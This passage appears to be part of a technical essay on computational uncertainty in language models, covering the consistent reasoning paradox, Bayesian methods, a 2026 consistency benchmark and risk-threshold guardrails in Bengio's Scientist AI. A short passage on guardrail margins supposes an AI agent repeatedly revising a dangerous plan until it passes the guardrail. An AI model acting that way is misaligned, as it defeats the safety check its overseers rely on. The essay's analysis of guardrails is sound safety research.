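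The experiments used an artificial dataset and several standard ones, with 5,287 to 57,247 training points. In one comparison, the new method matched the predictions of a popular iterative method and had nearly the same log score with half the computation. Another comparison was with SVGP, which summarises the data by a small set of chosen points. The new method had a lower error and a better log score than SVGP on every dataset. Both methods used the same points, and the kernel settings favoured SVGP.

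The better accuracy takes more computation, which grows with $n^2 i$ for the new method, compared with $n i^2$ for SVGP when $i$ is the number of chosen points. With $n = 50{,}000$ measurements and $i = 500$, the new method takes roughly 100 times as much work as SVGP, though still about 100 times less than the exact solution. A later paper, *Computation-Aware Gaussian Processes* (2024), presents a version whose inference takes linear time.

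A good log score doesn't show that the error bars are calibrated, and later work found that they often aren't. Hegde, Adil and Cockayne (2024), in *Calibrated Computation-Aware Gaussian Processes*, report that the most common version is too cautious, sometimes dramatically. They prove that the final error bars are calibrated if the equation solver's are, and propose a solver that works well when run for only a few steps. *Affine Tracing* (2026) likewise attributes poor calibration in one version to its solver, BayesCG. By contrast, *Probabilistic Linear Solvers for Machine Learning* (2020) found in tests on airline delays that an uncorrected solver was generally overconfident, and that every correction tested made it cautious instead.

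Applying this method to a language model's answers would be hard. The split in the variance is exact because each step takes a weighted sum of measurements, and a half-finished multiplication or proof doesn't have that form. The usual kernels also fit a language model's irregular errors poorly.

### The consistent reasoning paradox

Both theories assign probabilities to the possible results of an unfinished calculation. Bastounis, Campodonico and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI* that for some questions a probability isn't enough, and that a trustworthy AI must sometimes reply "I don't know".

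In one of their examples, a chemotherapy patient needs a total dose of 1, in the shortest total time, from two treatments that deliver $a_1$ and $a_2$ per second. If $a_1$ is 1/10 and $a_2$ is 1/2, the answer is to use only the second treatment, for two seconds. If the rates are equal, any division of the dose between the treatments takes the same time. The problem is difficult because a number can be described in many ways. A question might give $a_1$ as "1/2" or as a computer program that prints better and better approximations to 1/2.

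If the two programs have printed the same digits so far, the rates may be equal or may differ at a later digit. An AI that always answers has to stop reading at some point and choose. To simplify, one can make it choose wrongly by putting a copy of its code inside the question. The programs print equal digits while they simulate the AI's response, then print different digits that make the treatment it didn't choose slightly stronger.

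Bastounis and colleagues prove that any AI that always answers, and accepts every equivalent wording, will be wrong on infinitely many such questions, however much time and memory it has. The paradox is that some AI gets them all right if each problem has only one permitted wording. The collection in the theorem contains only one tie, so in the simplified version a program could memorise the answer to that question and, for every other question, compare digits until they differ.

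A second AI can't reliably catch the mistakes either. Even a checker that uses random choices must have at most a 50% chance of being right on at least one question. If its chance were above 50% on every question, a program could work through its possible random choices until more than half of them led to the same verdict, and that verdict would always be right. But no program can always be right on these questions.

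The way out is to let the AI give up. Let $A(\iota, n)$ be 1 if the AI has found an answer to question $\iota$ and proved it correct within $n$ minutes, and 0 otherwise. The "I don't know" function is the limit

$$\Xi(\iota) = \lim_{n \to \infty} A(\iota, n)$$

Once $A$ reaches 1 it stays there, so a 1 is conclusive, but a 0 is not, because the AI might still find a proof later. In the treatment example, the AI compares digits until it finds a difference or runs out of time. If it finds a difference, it gives the answer with a proof, and otherwise it replies "I don't know". With enough time it answers every question except the tie. Bastounis and colleagues prove that no program can calculate $\Xi$ for all these questions, even without a time limit, so the AI can't work out in advance which ones it will eventually solve. They call an AI trustworthy if it is never wrong, and they show that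 any such AI implicitly computes a function of this kind.

### Does the paradox apply to language models?

The theorem is about numbers described by programs, where no fixed amount of computation is always enough. It doesn't cover most of the approximation errors discussed so far. For example, a question about 4,387 × 6,952 gives every digit of both numbers, so an exact method finishes in a few steps.

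The proof also assumes that the AI accepts questions of any length. Bastounis and colleagues argue that an AI with human-level intelligence would have to, because a person could scroll to the last digit of a number of any length. Current language models do have a limit, and the question that the proof shows an AI will fail may not fit within it. That question is at most about 3,300 characters longer than the AI's own program, if the program is written in MATLAB. A model with 100 billion parameters of two bytes each takes up 200 billion bytes, while a prompt of a million tokens is only about 4 million characters. Bastounis and colleagues reply that the question needs only the code that handles arithmetic, which is usually a small part of the program. This reply is less convincing for a neural network, where the same feature can help with both a sum and the year of a citation.

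In tests, ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude answered one version of the treatment problem correctly and another incorrectly. These are a few chosen examples from 2024, and the errors could easily have had ordinary causes.

Bastounis and colleagues conclude that an AI can't be "almost sure" of its answers. Their theorem concerns a checker's chance of being right on each individual question, including the worst one. Calibration is an average over many questions, so the theorem doesn't rule out accurate confidences between 50% and 100%. If an AI is certain to fail on 5% of the questions people ask and answers the rest correctly, a confidence of 95% in each answer is calibrated. A logical inductor could likewise assign a probability to one treatment being stronger while the digits still agree.

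An average of this kind does not protect against someone who writes questions to make the AI fail. To handle such questions, Bastounis and colleagues suggest adding specialised solvers to a chatbot, each of which covers one kind of problem and stops without an answer if its time runs out. The chatbot would then be reliable on those problems, as long as the prompt identified the kind of problem.

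## Can uncertainty be built into a language model?

Probabilistic numerics puts an error bar on an unfinished calculation, but an ordinary language model gives only a probability. If it gives 60% to an answer to a multiplication problem, that number doesn't show whether more examples or a longer calculation would change it. Some researchers have tried to design models that supply this information. They give the model a distribution over its weights, train it to predict two answers to the same question, or train it to answer questions about the exact posterior.

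### A distribution over weights

A trained network has one value for each of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Many other values would fit the training data about as well, and they may lead to different answers on a new question. A Bayesian neural network keeps a probability distribution over the weights $\theta$ and averages the predictions of $S$ networks drawn from it:

$$Q(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} Q(y \mid x, \theta_s)$$

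Estimating a probability distribution over all the weights in a large language model takes too much memory and computation. Bayesian LoRA estimates one only for the weights in a small addition to the model. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, leaves the original weights unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices to some of the model's large weight matrices. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has 16.8 million weights, while a rank-8 addition to it has 65,536. A common method is to train the addition as usual and then fit a normal distribution around the trained weights. This distribution is wide in directions where changing the weights barely affects the fit to the training data.

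An epistemic neural network gets a similar spread of answers from a single model with an extra random input $z$. A small added network $g$ reads the hidden state $h(x)$ together with $z$ and adjusts the main network's output $f(x)$:

$$\text{output}(x, z) = f(x) + g(h(x), z)$$

Training pushes the outputs for different values of $z$ to agree on the training examples, but they can still differ elsewhere. The large network runs once per question, and only the small one has to run many times.

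With either method, researchers often measure disagreement as the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. If half the networks give a product a probability of 90% and the other half give it 30%, the average is 60% and the disagreement is 0.20, out of a total entropy of 0.67. If every network gives 60%, the disagreement is zero, and researchers usually attribute all of the uncertainty to chance.

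That interpretation is wrong for multiplication, which involves no chance. The sampled networks all have the same number of layers. If the full calculation needs more layers than that, they can all give the same well-calibrated 60%. They can also all give the same wrong answer, as Lahlou and colleagues pointed out. Disagreement shows that the training examples did not determine the answer, so it detects a failed computation only when the failure differs between networks.

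Where training examples come from determines whether having too few of them means having too little data. In simulation-based inference, scientists train a network on simulated outcomes, as in the wet-grass example. Simulating more days adds no information about the real weather, because the scientist already has the program that generates the days. If a network has trained on only 500 simulated days, disagreement among the sampled networks is computational uncertainty. Some researchers in the field use Bayesian neural networks to account for it. Disagreement is also computational uncertainty when a model trains on computer-generated arithmetic examples. When a model trains on ordinary text, disagreement reflects both computational uncertainty and uncertainty from limited data.

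Even with simulated data, disagreement among the sampled networks reflects only the error that more examples would remove. If the network is too small to represent the posterior, more simulations will make the sampled networks agree on an inaccurate approximation.

### Predicting two answers

In 2024, Johnson and colleagues proposed training a model to predict pairs of answers. The model predicts one answer to a question, receives that answer, and then predicts a second, independent answer to the same question. If the model already had all the relevant information, the first answer would not help it predict the second, so any improvement shows that it lacked some relevant information.

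Suppose a bent coin lands heads 60% of the time and the model has learned this. After one toss lands heads, the model should still give heads a 60% probability on the next toss. Now suppose the coin comes from a bag in which 60% of the coins have two heads and the rest have two tails. The model should again give heads 60% on the first toss, but if that toss lands heads, it should give heads 100% on the second.

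To put a number on this, let $p$ be the true probability of an answer $y$, which may vary among questions that the model can't tell apart. The best first prediction is the average of $p$, and the best prediction that both answers will be $y$ is the average of $p^2$. Together they give the variance of $p$:

$$\text{Var}(p) = Q(y, y) - Q(y)^2$$

For the bent coin this is 0.36 − 0.36 = 0, and for the bag it is 0.60 − 0.36 = 0.24. Nobody has to know $p$ for any question, but the training data must contain two independent answers to each.

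A product behaves like a coin from the bag. Both answers in every training pair are the same number, so the model only has to learn to copy the first. Its second prediction is then 100% for every product, and the variance is $q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the first prediction, so the variance adds no information to $q$. It does show that the doubt isn't due to chance, but that already follows from multiplication having a single answer. The variance also can't distinguish missing data from missing computation, because a model that never learned the date of a battle would copy the first answer too.

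The pair is more useful when an answer can be written in several ways. Suppose a model gives 60% to the right product, and half of the reference answers have commas. It then gives 30% to the exact text "30,498,424". If that text appears as the first answer, only the commas remain in doubt, so the model gives 50% to the same text as the second answer. Dividing 0.3 by 0.5 gives 0.6, the model's confidence in the number itself. Unlike semantic entropy, this calculation needs only two probabilities.

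### Intervals added from outside

Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues are developing the Scientist AI at the research organisation LawZero. They noted in 2025 that most work combining deep learning with Bayesian methods had put a probability distribution over a network's weights. They proposed instead to put the distribution over theories of how the world works, using a single network that generates explanations of the data. A second network, the inference machine, learns to answer questions from examples that these theories generate.

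The first network may find the right theories but give them slightly wrong probabilities. For this case, Bengio and colleagues suggest putting a confidence interval around each probability, using existing methods for estimating a trained network's errors. A guardrail, a system that blocks dangerous actions, could then apply a stricter threshold when the interval is wide. These intervals would come from separate methods applied to the network, and they would not reveal a theory the network had missed.

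Conformal prediction is one candidate for producing the intervals, but it needs example questions whose exact posteriors are known. Small problems can supply these, since a computer can easily add up the four combinations of rain and sprinkler. But the errors are likely to be largest on big problems, where nobody can calculate the exact posterior. Intervals fitted to small problems could therefore be much too narrow for big ones.

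Limited computation can also distort the choice between theories. The probability of a theory depends on how well it predicts the data, which the inference machine has to estimate. If a theory takes too much computation to apply, the machine tends to underestimate how well it fits. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, the machine would favor approximate chemical theories over quantum physics for large molecules, even though quantum physics is more general. This preference is often sensible, but it means approximation error can affect which explanations the system considers before it answers any question.

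### Asking about the exact posterior

In the 2026 version, the network that answers questions, called the Predictor, can also express uncertainty about its own calculation. Since a statement about the exact posterior $P_n$ is either true or false, a user can ask the Predictor whether it is true. According to Bengio and colleagues, the entropy of the Predictor's output $Q$ on these questions measures uncertainty due to insufficient computation.

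Suppose the Predictor gives rain a 60% chance. That number doesn't show why the forecast is uncertain, so the user also asks whether $P_n$ for rain is between 55% and 65%. If the Predictor gives that a 98% chance, more calculation is unlikely to change the forecast much, and only new weather records are likely to help. If it gives 30%, a longer calculation could change the forecast a lot. Neither a distribution over weights nor a pair of answers can make this distinction in general.

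For a product, the two questions are the same, because asking whether $P_n$ exceeds 50% amounts to asking whether the answer is right.

Asking about several thresholds gives a whole distribution for $P_n$. In an invented example, the Predictor gives these answers about the chance that an action causes serious harm:

| Statement about the exact posterior | Predictor's probability |
|---|---|
| It is below 0.2% | 5% |
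| It is below 1% | 85% |
| It is below 2% | 95% |

The central 90% interval runs from 0.2% to 2%, and there is a 15% chance that the exact posterior is at least 1%. These answers also limit what the Predictor can consistently say about the harm itself. By the same reasoning as in the no-drift test, its direct estimate should equal the average of the values that the exact calculation might give. Using the lowest value in each range, this average is at least

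$$0.80 \times 0.2\% + 0.10 \times 1\% + 0.05 \times 2\% = 0.36\%$$

A direct estimate of 0.6% is consistent with the table, but one of 0.3% would contradict it.

The threshold answers come from the same network as the original estimate, so they can be wrong too. Checking whether $P_n$ is below 1% can take as much work as calculating $P_n$, and a network that misses an explanation may also assign high probability to its estimate being nearly exact. P(True) has a similar weakness. Researchers would need to test calibration on threshold questions using problems small enough to solve exactly, and good calibration on those might not carry over to larger problems.

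### Training towards a posterior nobody can calculate

Bengio and colleagues require a training objective $J$ that is zero only when the Predictor matches the exact posterior on every question:

$$J(P_n) = 0, \qquad J(Q) > 0 \ \text{ for every } Q \ne P_n$$

Penalising inconsistencies during training can move a network towards a target that nobody can calculate. The 2025 paper suggests methods such as GFlowNets, which train a network to generate explanations in proportion to a score that is easy to compute.

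The wet-grass example shows why this can work. Multiplying the prior by the probability of wet grass gives 0.126 for rain alone, 0.192 for the sprinkler alone and 0.059 for both. Suppose a network gives 40% each to rain alone and the sprinkler alone. The ratio of those two probabilities is 1, but it should be 0.126/0.192, or 0.66, so the network gets a penalty. The denominator in Bayes' rule, which is the hard part to calculate, cancels out of this ratio. Only the exact posterior (33% rain alone, 51% sprinkler alone and 16% both) matches all the ratios.

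With 40 unstated variables, there are about a trillion explanations, and training can compare only a small sample of them. The approximation error is the inconsistency that remains in comparisons that training never made or didn't fully correct.

The training data also need preparation, because most text records what people say, which is often false. Bengio and colleagues would store a claim from the Flat Earth Society as a record that the society made the claim. The claim's truth would be a separate hidden variable, and the Predictor would have to estimate the probability that the claim is true. Separating what is true from what people would say should help prevent the kind of imitation that makes a chatbot's stated confidence hard to interpret.

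The separation depends on the Predictor learning what the factual questions mean, mostly from indirect evidence. Bengio and colleagues treat this as an assumption to test experimentally, for example by checking whether paraphrasing or translating a question changes the probability. Their paper sets out requirements and proofs for such a system but does not report results from a trained Predictor.

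### Averaging over explanations

The Predictor can answer immediately or spend more computation on a question. For the slower answer, another trained component called the Explainer proposes hidden statements that might bear on the question. The Predictor estimates how likely each is to be true and how likely the answer is in each case, then averages the results. Exact inference would sum over every possible hidden statement, while the Explainer selects a few that seem relevant.

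Suppose the question is whether a conjecture is true, and the Explainer proposes a sketch of a proof. The Predictor gives the sketch a 70% chance of being sound. It gives the conjecture 95% if the sketch is sound and 30% if it isn't. The average is

$$0.70 \times 0.95 + 0.30 \times 0.30 = 75.5\%$$

Exact probabilities would give the same result by both routes. If the Predictor's immediate answer was 60%, the two answers differ by 15.5 points, so at least one is off by 7.75 points or more. This check doesn't require knowing whether the conjecture is true, but it can miss errors, because both routes use the same network and may be wrong in the same direction. Bengio and colleagues describe the Explainer as a way to save computation, and say that it isn't an independent source of truth.

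### Do current models pass this test?

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested whether seven current models already give consistent answers by the two routes, without any training for it. The test uses the law of total probability:

$$P(X) = \sum_z P(z)\,P(X \mid z)$$

Here $X$ is the event and $z$ ranges over the possible states of something hidden. In one item, three sources report on whether a textile plant will close. Careful sources are right 85% of the time and careless ones 55% of the time, and the model has to judge from each source's track record whether it is careful or careless. By exact calculation, one newspaper has a 0.258 chance of being careful. The plant will close with probability 0.114 if the newspaper is careful and 0.374 if it is careless, so the overall probability is 0.307.

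Potash put each question to the model separately, so no answer could influence another. The gap is the difference in log-odds between the direct answer and the answer obtained by combining the parts. Near 50%, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points. Other items involved diagnosing a faulty machine or judging a claim with several parts. Some items stated every probability, while others used words such as "usually".

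A gap can also arise because a model's answers change with the wording. Potash therefore asked some questions in three wordings and subtracted the part of the gap due to this noise:

$$\text{persistent gap}^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \bar r_i^{\,2} - \frac{\hat\sigma^2}{3}$$

Here $\bar r_i$ is the average gap over the three wordings of test case $i$, and $\hat\sigma^2$ is the variance due to rewording. These are the results in log-odds:

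| Model | Mean gap | Persistent gap | Rewording noise | Error against the truth | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.34 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 4,400 |
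| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.53 | 0.41 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 1,100 |

The two most consistent models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, had mean gaps below two percentage points. GLM and Gemini had the same mean gap, but most of GLM's came from wording, so averaging several answers would reduce it. More of Gemini's gap persisted across wordings. This persistent gap was clearly above zero for GPT-6.1 Sol, DeepSeek, Gemini and Haiku. It can exceed the mean gap because it is a root-mean-square, which gives extra weight to large gaps. The estimates are imprecise because they rest on only 83 test cases.

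A large gap between a model's two answers was a useful sign of error. When Gemini's two answers differed by at most 0.1, its direct answer was off by 0.41 on average, compared with 1.68 when they differed by more than 0.5. Some of this difference is inevitable, because two answers that are far apart can't both be close to the truth. A small gap is less informative. GPT-6.1 Sol's two answers differed by only 0.08 on average, but its average error was 0.34. Much of every model's error came from turning words like "usually" into numbers.

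The items that state every probability best isolate approximation error, because the exact answer follows from the prompt. No model's mean gap was above 0.055 on the simpler items, but on claims with several parts the mean gap ranged from 0.012 for GPT-6.1 Sol to 0.376 for Claude Haiku 5.5.

More reasoning did not seem to help. When a model wrote more in response to one wording of a question than another, its answers were neither more nor less consistent. This fits the earlier finding that forcing models to reason longer did not reliably improve calibration.

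The results are a reason for caution about the Explainer. For each of the seven models, the combined answer was closer to the truth than the direct answer in only 39–49% of cases. When the two answers differed a lot, the combined one was usually better for Gemini and usually worse for Haiku. A Predictor trained to be consistent might do better, especially with an Explainer that chooses useful hidden statements, whereas in Potash's test the hidden variable came with the question.

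### What happens before the limit?

Bengio and colleagues argue that the Predictor becomes accurate with enough data and computation. Any real system has a limited amount of both, so this result doesn't show how large the system's error is when someone uses it.

Suppose we call the Predictor overconfident when it puts the probability of a harm below 1% but the exact posterior is above 2%. Bengio and colleagues prove that the share of questions on which this happens approaches zero as training continues. They assume that the share of questions with an error above some limit approaches zero, and that the limit itself shrinks to zero. Every overconfident answer is off by more than one percentage point, so the result follows immediately once the limit is below one point. The result therefore depends almost entirely on the assumption that training converges. Having $P_n$ as the only perfect solution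 doesn't guarantee this, since training can get stuck or run out of time before it gets close.

Bengio and colleagues reply that asymptotic guarantees are standard in learning theory. They expect the Explainer to reduce the error when the system answers a question, and they would handle the remaining error by adding safety margins and declining to answer when uncertainty is large. These measures are reasonable, but they require an estimate of the error. The group leaves an explicit estimator for the error in the predicted risk to future work. Such an estimator would bring back something like the separate intervals of 2025.

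A margin that is usually large enough can also fail for many of the actions a system permits. Suppose a system reviews 10,000 proposed actions and the error exceeds the margin on 1% of them, or up to 100 actions. If only 200 actions pass and most of the large errors are underestimates of harm, up to half of the permitted actions could be more harmful than the margin allows for. An AI agent that keeps revising a dangerous plan until it passes would make this worse.

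A separate safety argument in the 2026 paper covers only harms that require many coordinated underestimates, so it doesn't need every estimate to be accurate. In the paper's example, a chatbot can seriously harm 100 users only if the Predictor wrongly approves 100 critical replies to each of them. If one Predictor in 100 makes any given error and the errors are independent, the chance of all 10,000 is $10^{-20{,}000}$. Bengio and colleagues call this figure illustrative, and their theorem doesn't assume independence. Errors in real networks often have a shared cause, such as the feature in Claude that affected both sums and citation years. The argument doesn't cover isolated mistakes due to limited computation, such as a single miscalculated drug interaction.

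### A guardrail with a 1% limit

Suppose a guardrail may allow an action only if the chance of serious harm is below 1%. The Predictor estimates 0.6%, and its threshold answers give the interval from 0.2% to 2% in the earlier table. A rule that uses only the estimate allows the action, while one that requires the whole interval to be below 1% blocks it.

A good argument against refusing is that, if the estimate is calibrated, about six in 1,000 actions with this estimate will cause harm, however wide the interval is. The 0.6% already takes the unfinished calculation into account. But calibration is very hard to check for rare harms, and an underestimate could be disastrous. The width of the interval also shows that more computation could change the decision, which is a reason to wait if a delay would do little harm.

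The interval covers only error in the calculation. If the true probability of a danger is 5% but the exact posterior is 0.6% because the data contain no sign of it, more computation will narrow the interval around 0.6%.

The guardrail in the 2026 paper compares the risk of releasing a prediction with the risk of withholding it, instead of using an absolute limit like this. It withholds the prediction if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by a set amount or more. Suppose the risk is 0.6% if the prediction is released. The log-odds rise by 0.18 if the risk of withholding it is 0.5%, and by 4.1 if that risk is 0.01%. A threshold of 1 would allow the first release and block the second, while an absolute limit of 1% would allow both. The comparison assumes that doing nothing is the cautious choice, and Bengio and colleagues say that cases where it isn't need separate analysis.

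Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, also proposes that a predictor report a set of probabilities, but to solve a different problem, which is that people may act on a forecast and so change the outcome. For example, if investors read a forecast about a start-up, a 10% chance of success and a 90% chance could each become correct if announced. Heitzig doesn't want the predictor to choose between them, so a fixed rule determines the set. In a simple case, the set is an interval between the chance of success without a forecast, say 40%, and the value that the forecast settles on after repeated updates for people's reactions, say 10%.

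More computation would not narrow this interval, because its width comes from how people react. If nobody reacts, the set shrinks to a single probability, even if the predictor has calculated that probability badly. The set therefore can't replace an interval for approximation error. But Heitzig also suggests using sets of probabilities in a guardrail, which would compare the highest probability in the set with the limit and then allow the action, refuse it or defer the decision.

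In the example, the highest value is 2%, so the guardrail blocks the action for now. Since the lowest value is only 0.2%, it could defer the final decision and have the Explainer propose more hidden statements. The action can go ahead if the interval then narrows to 0.4–0.8%, but the block becomes final if it narrows to 1.2–1.8%.
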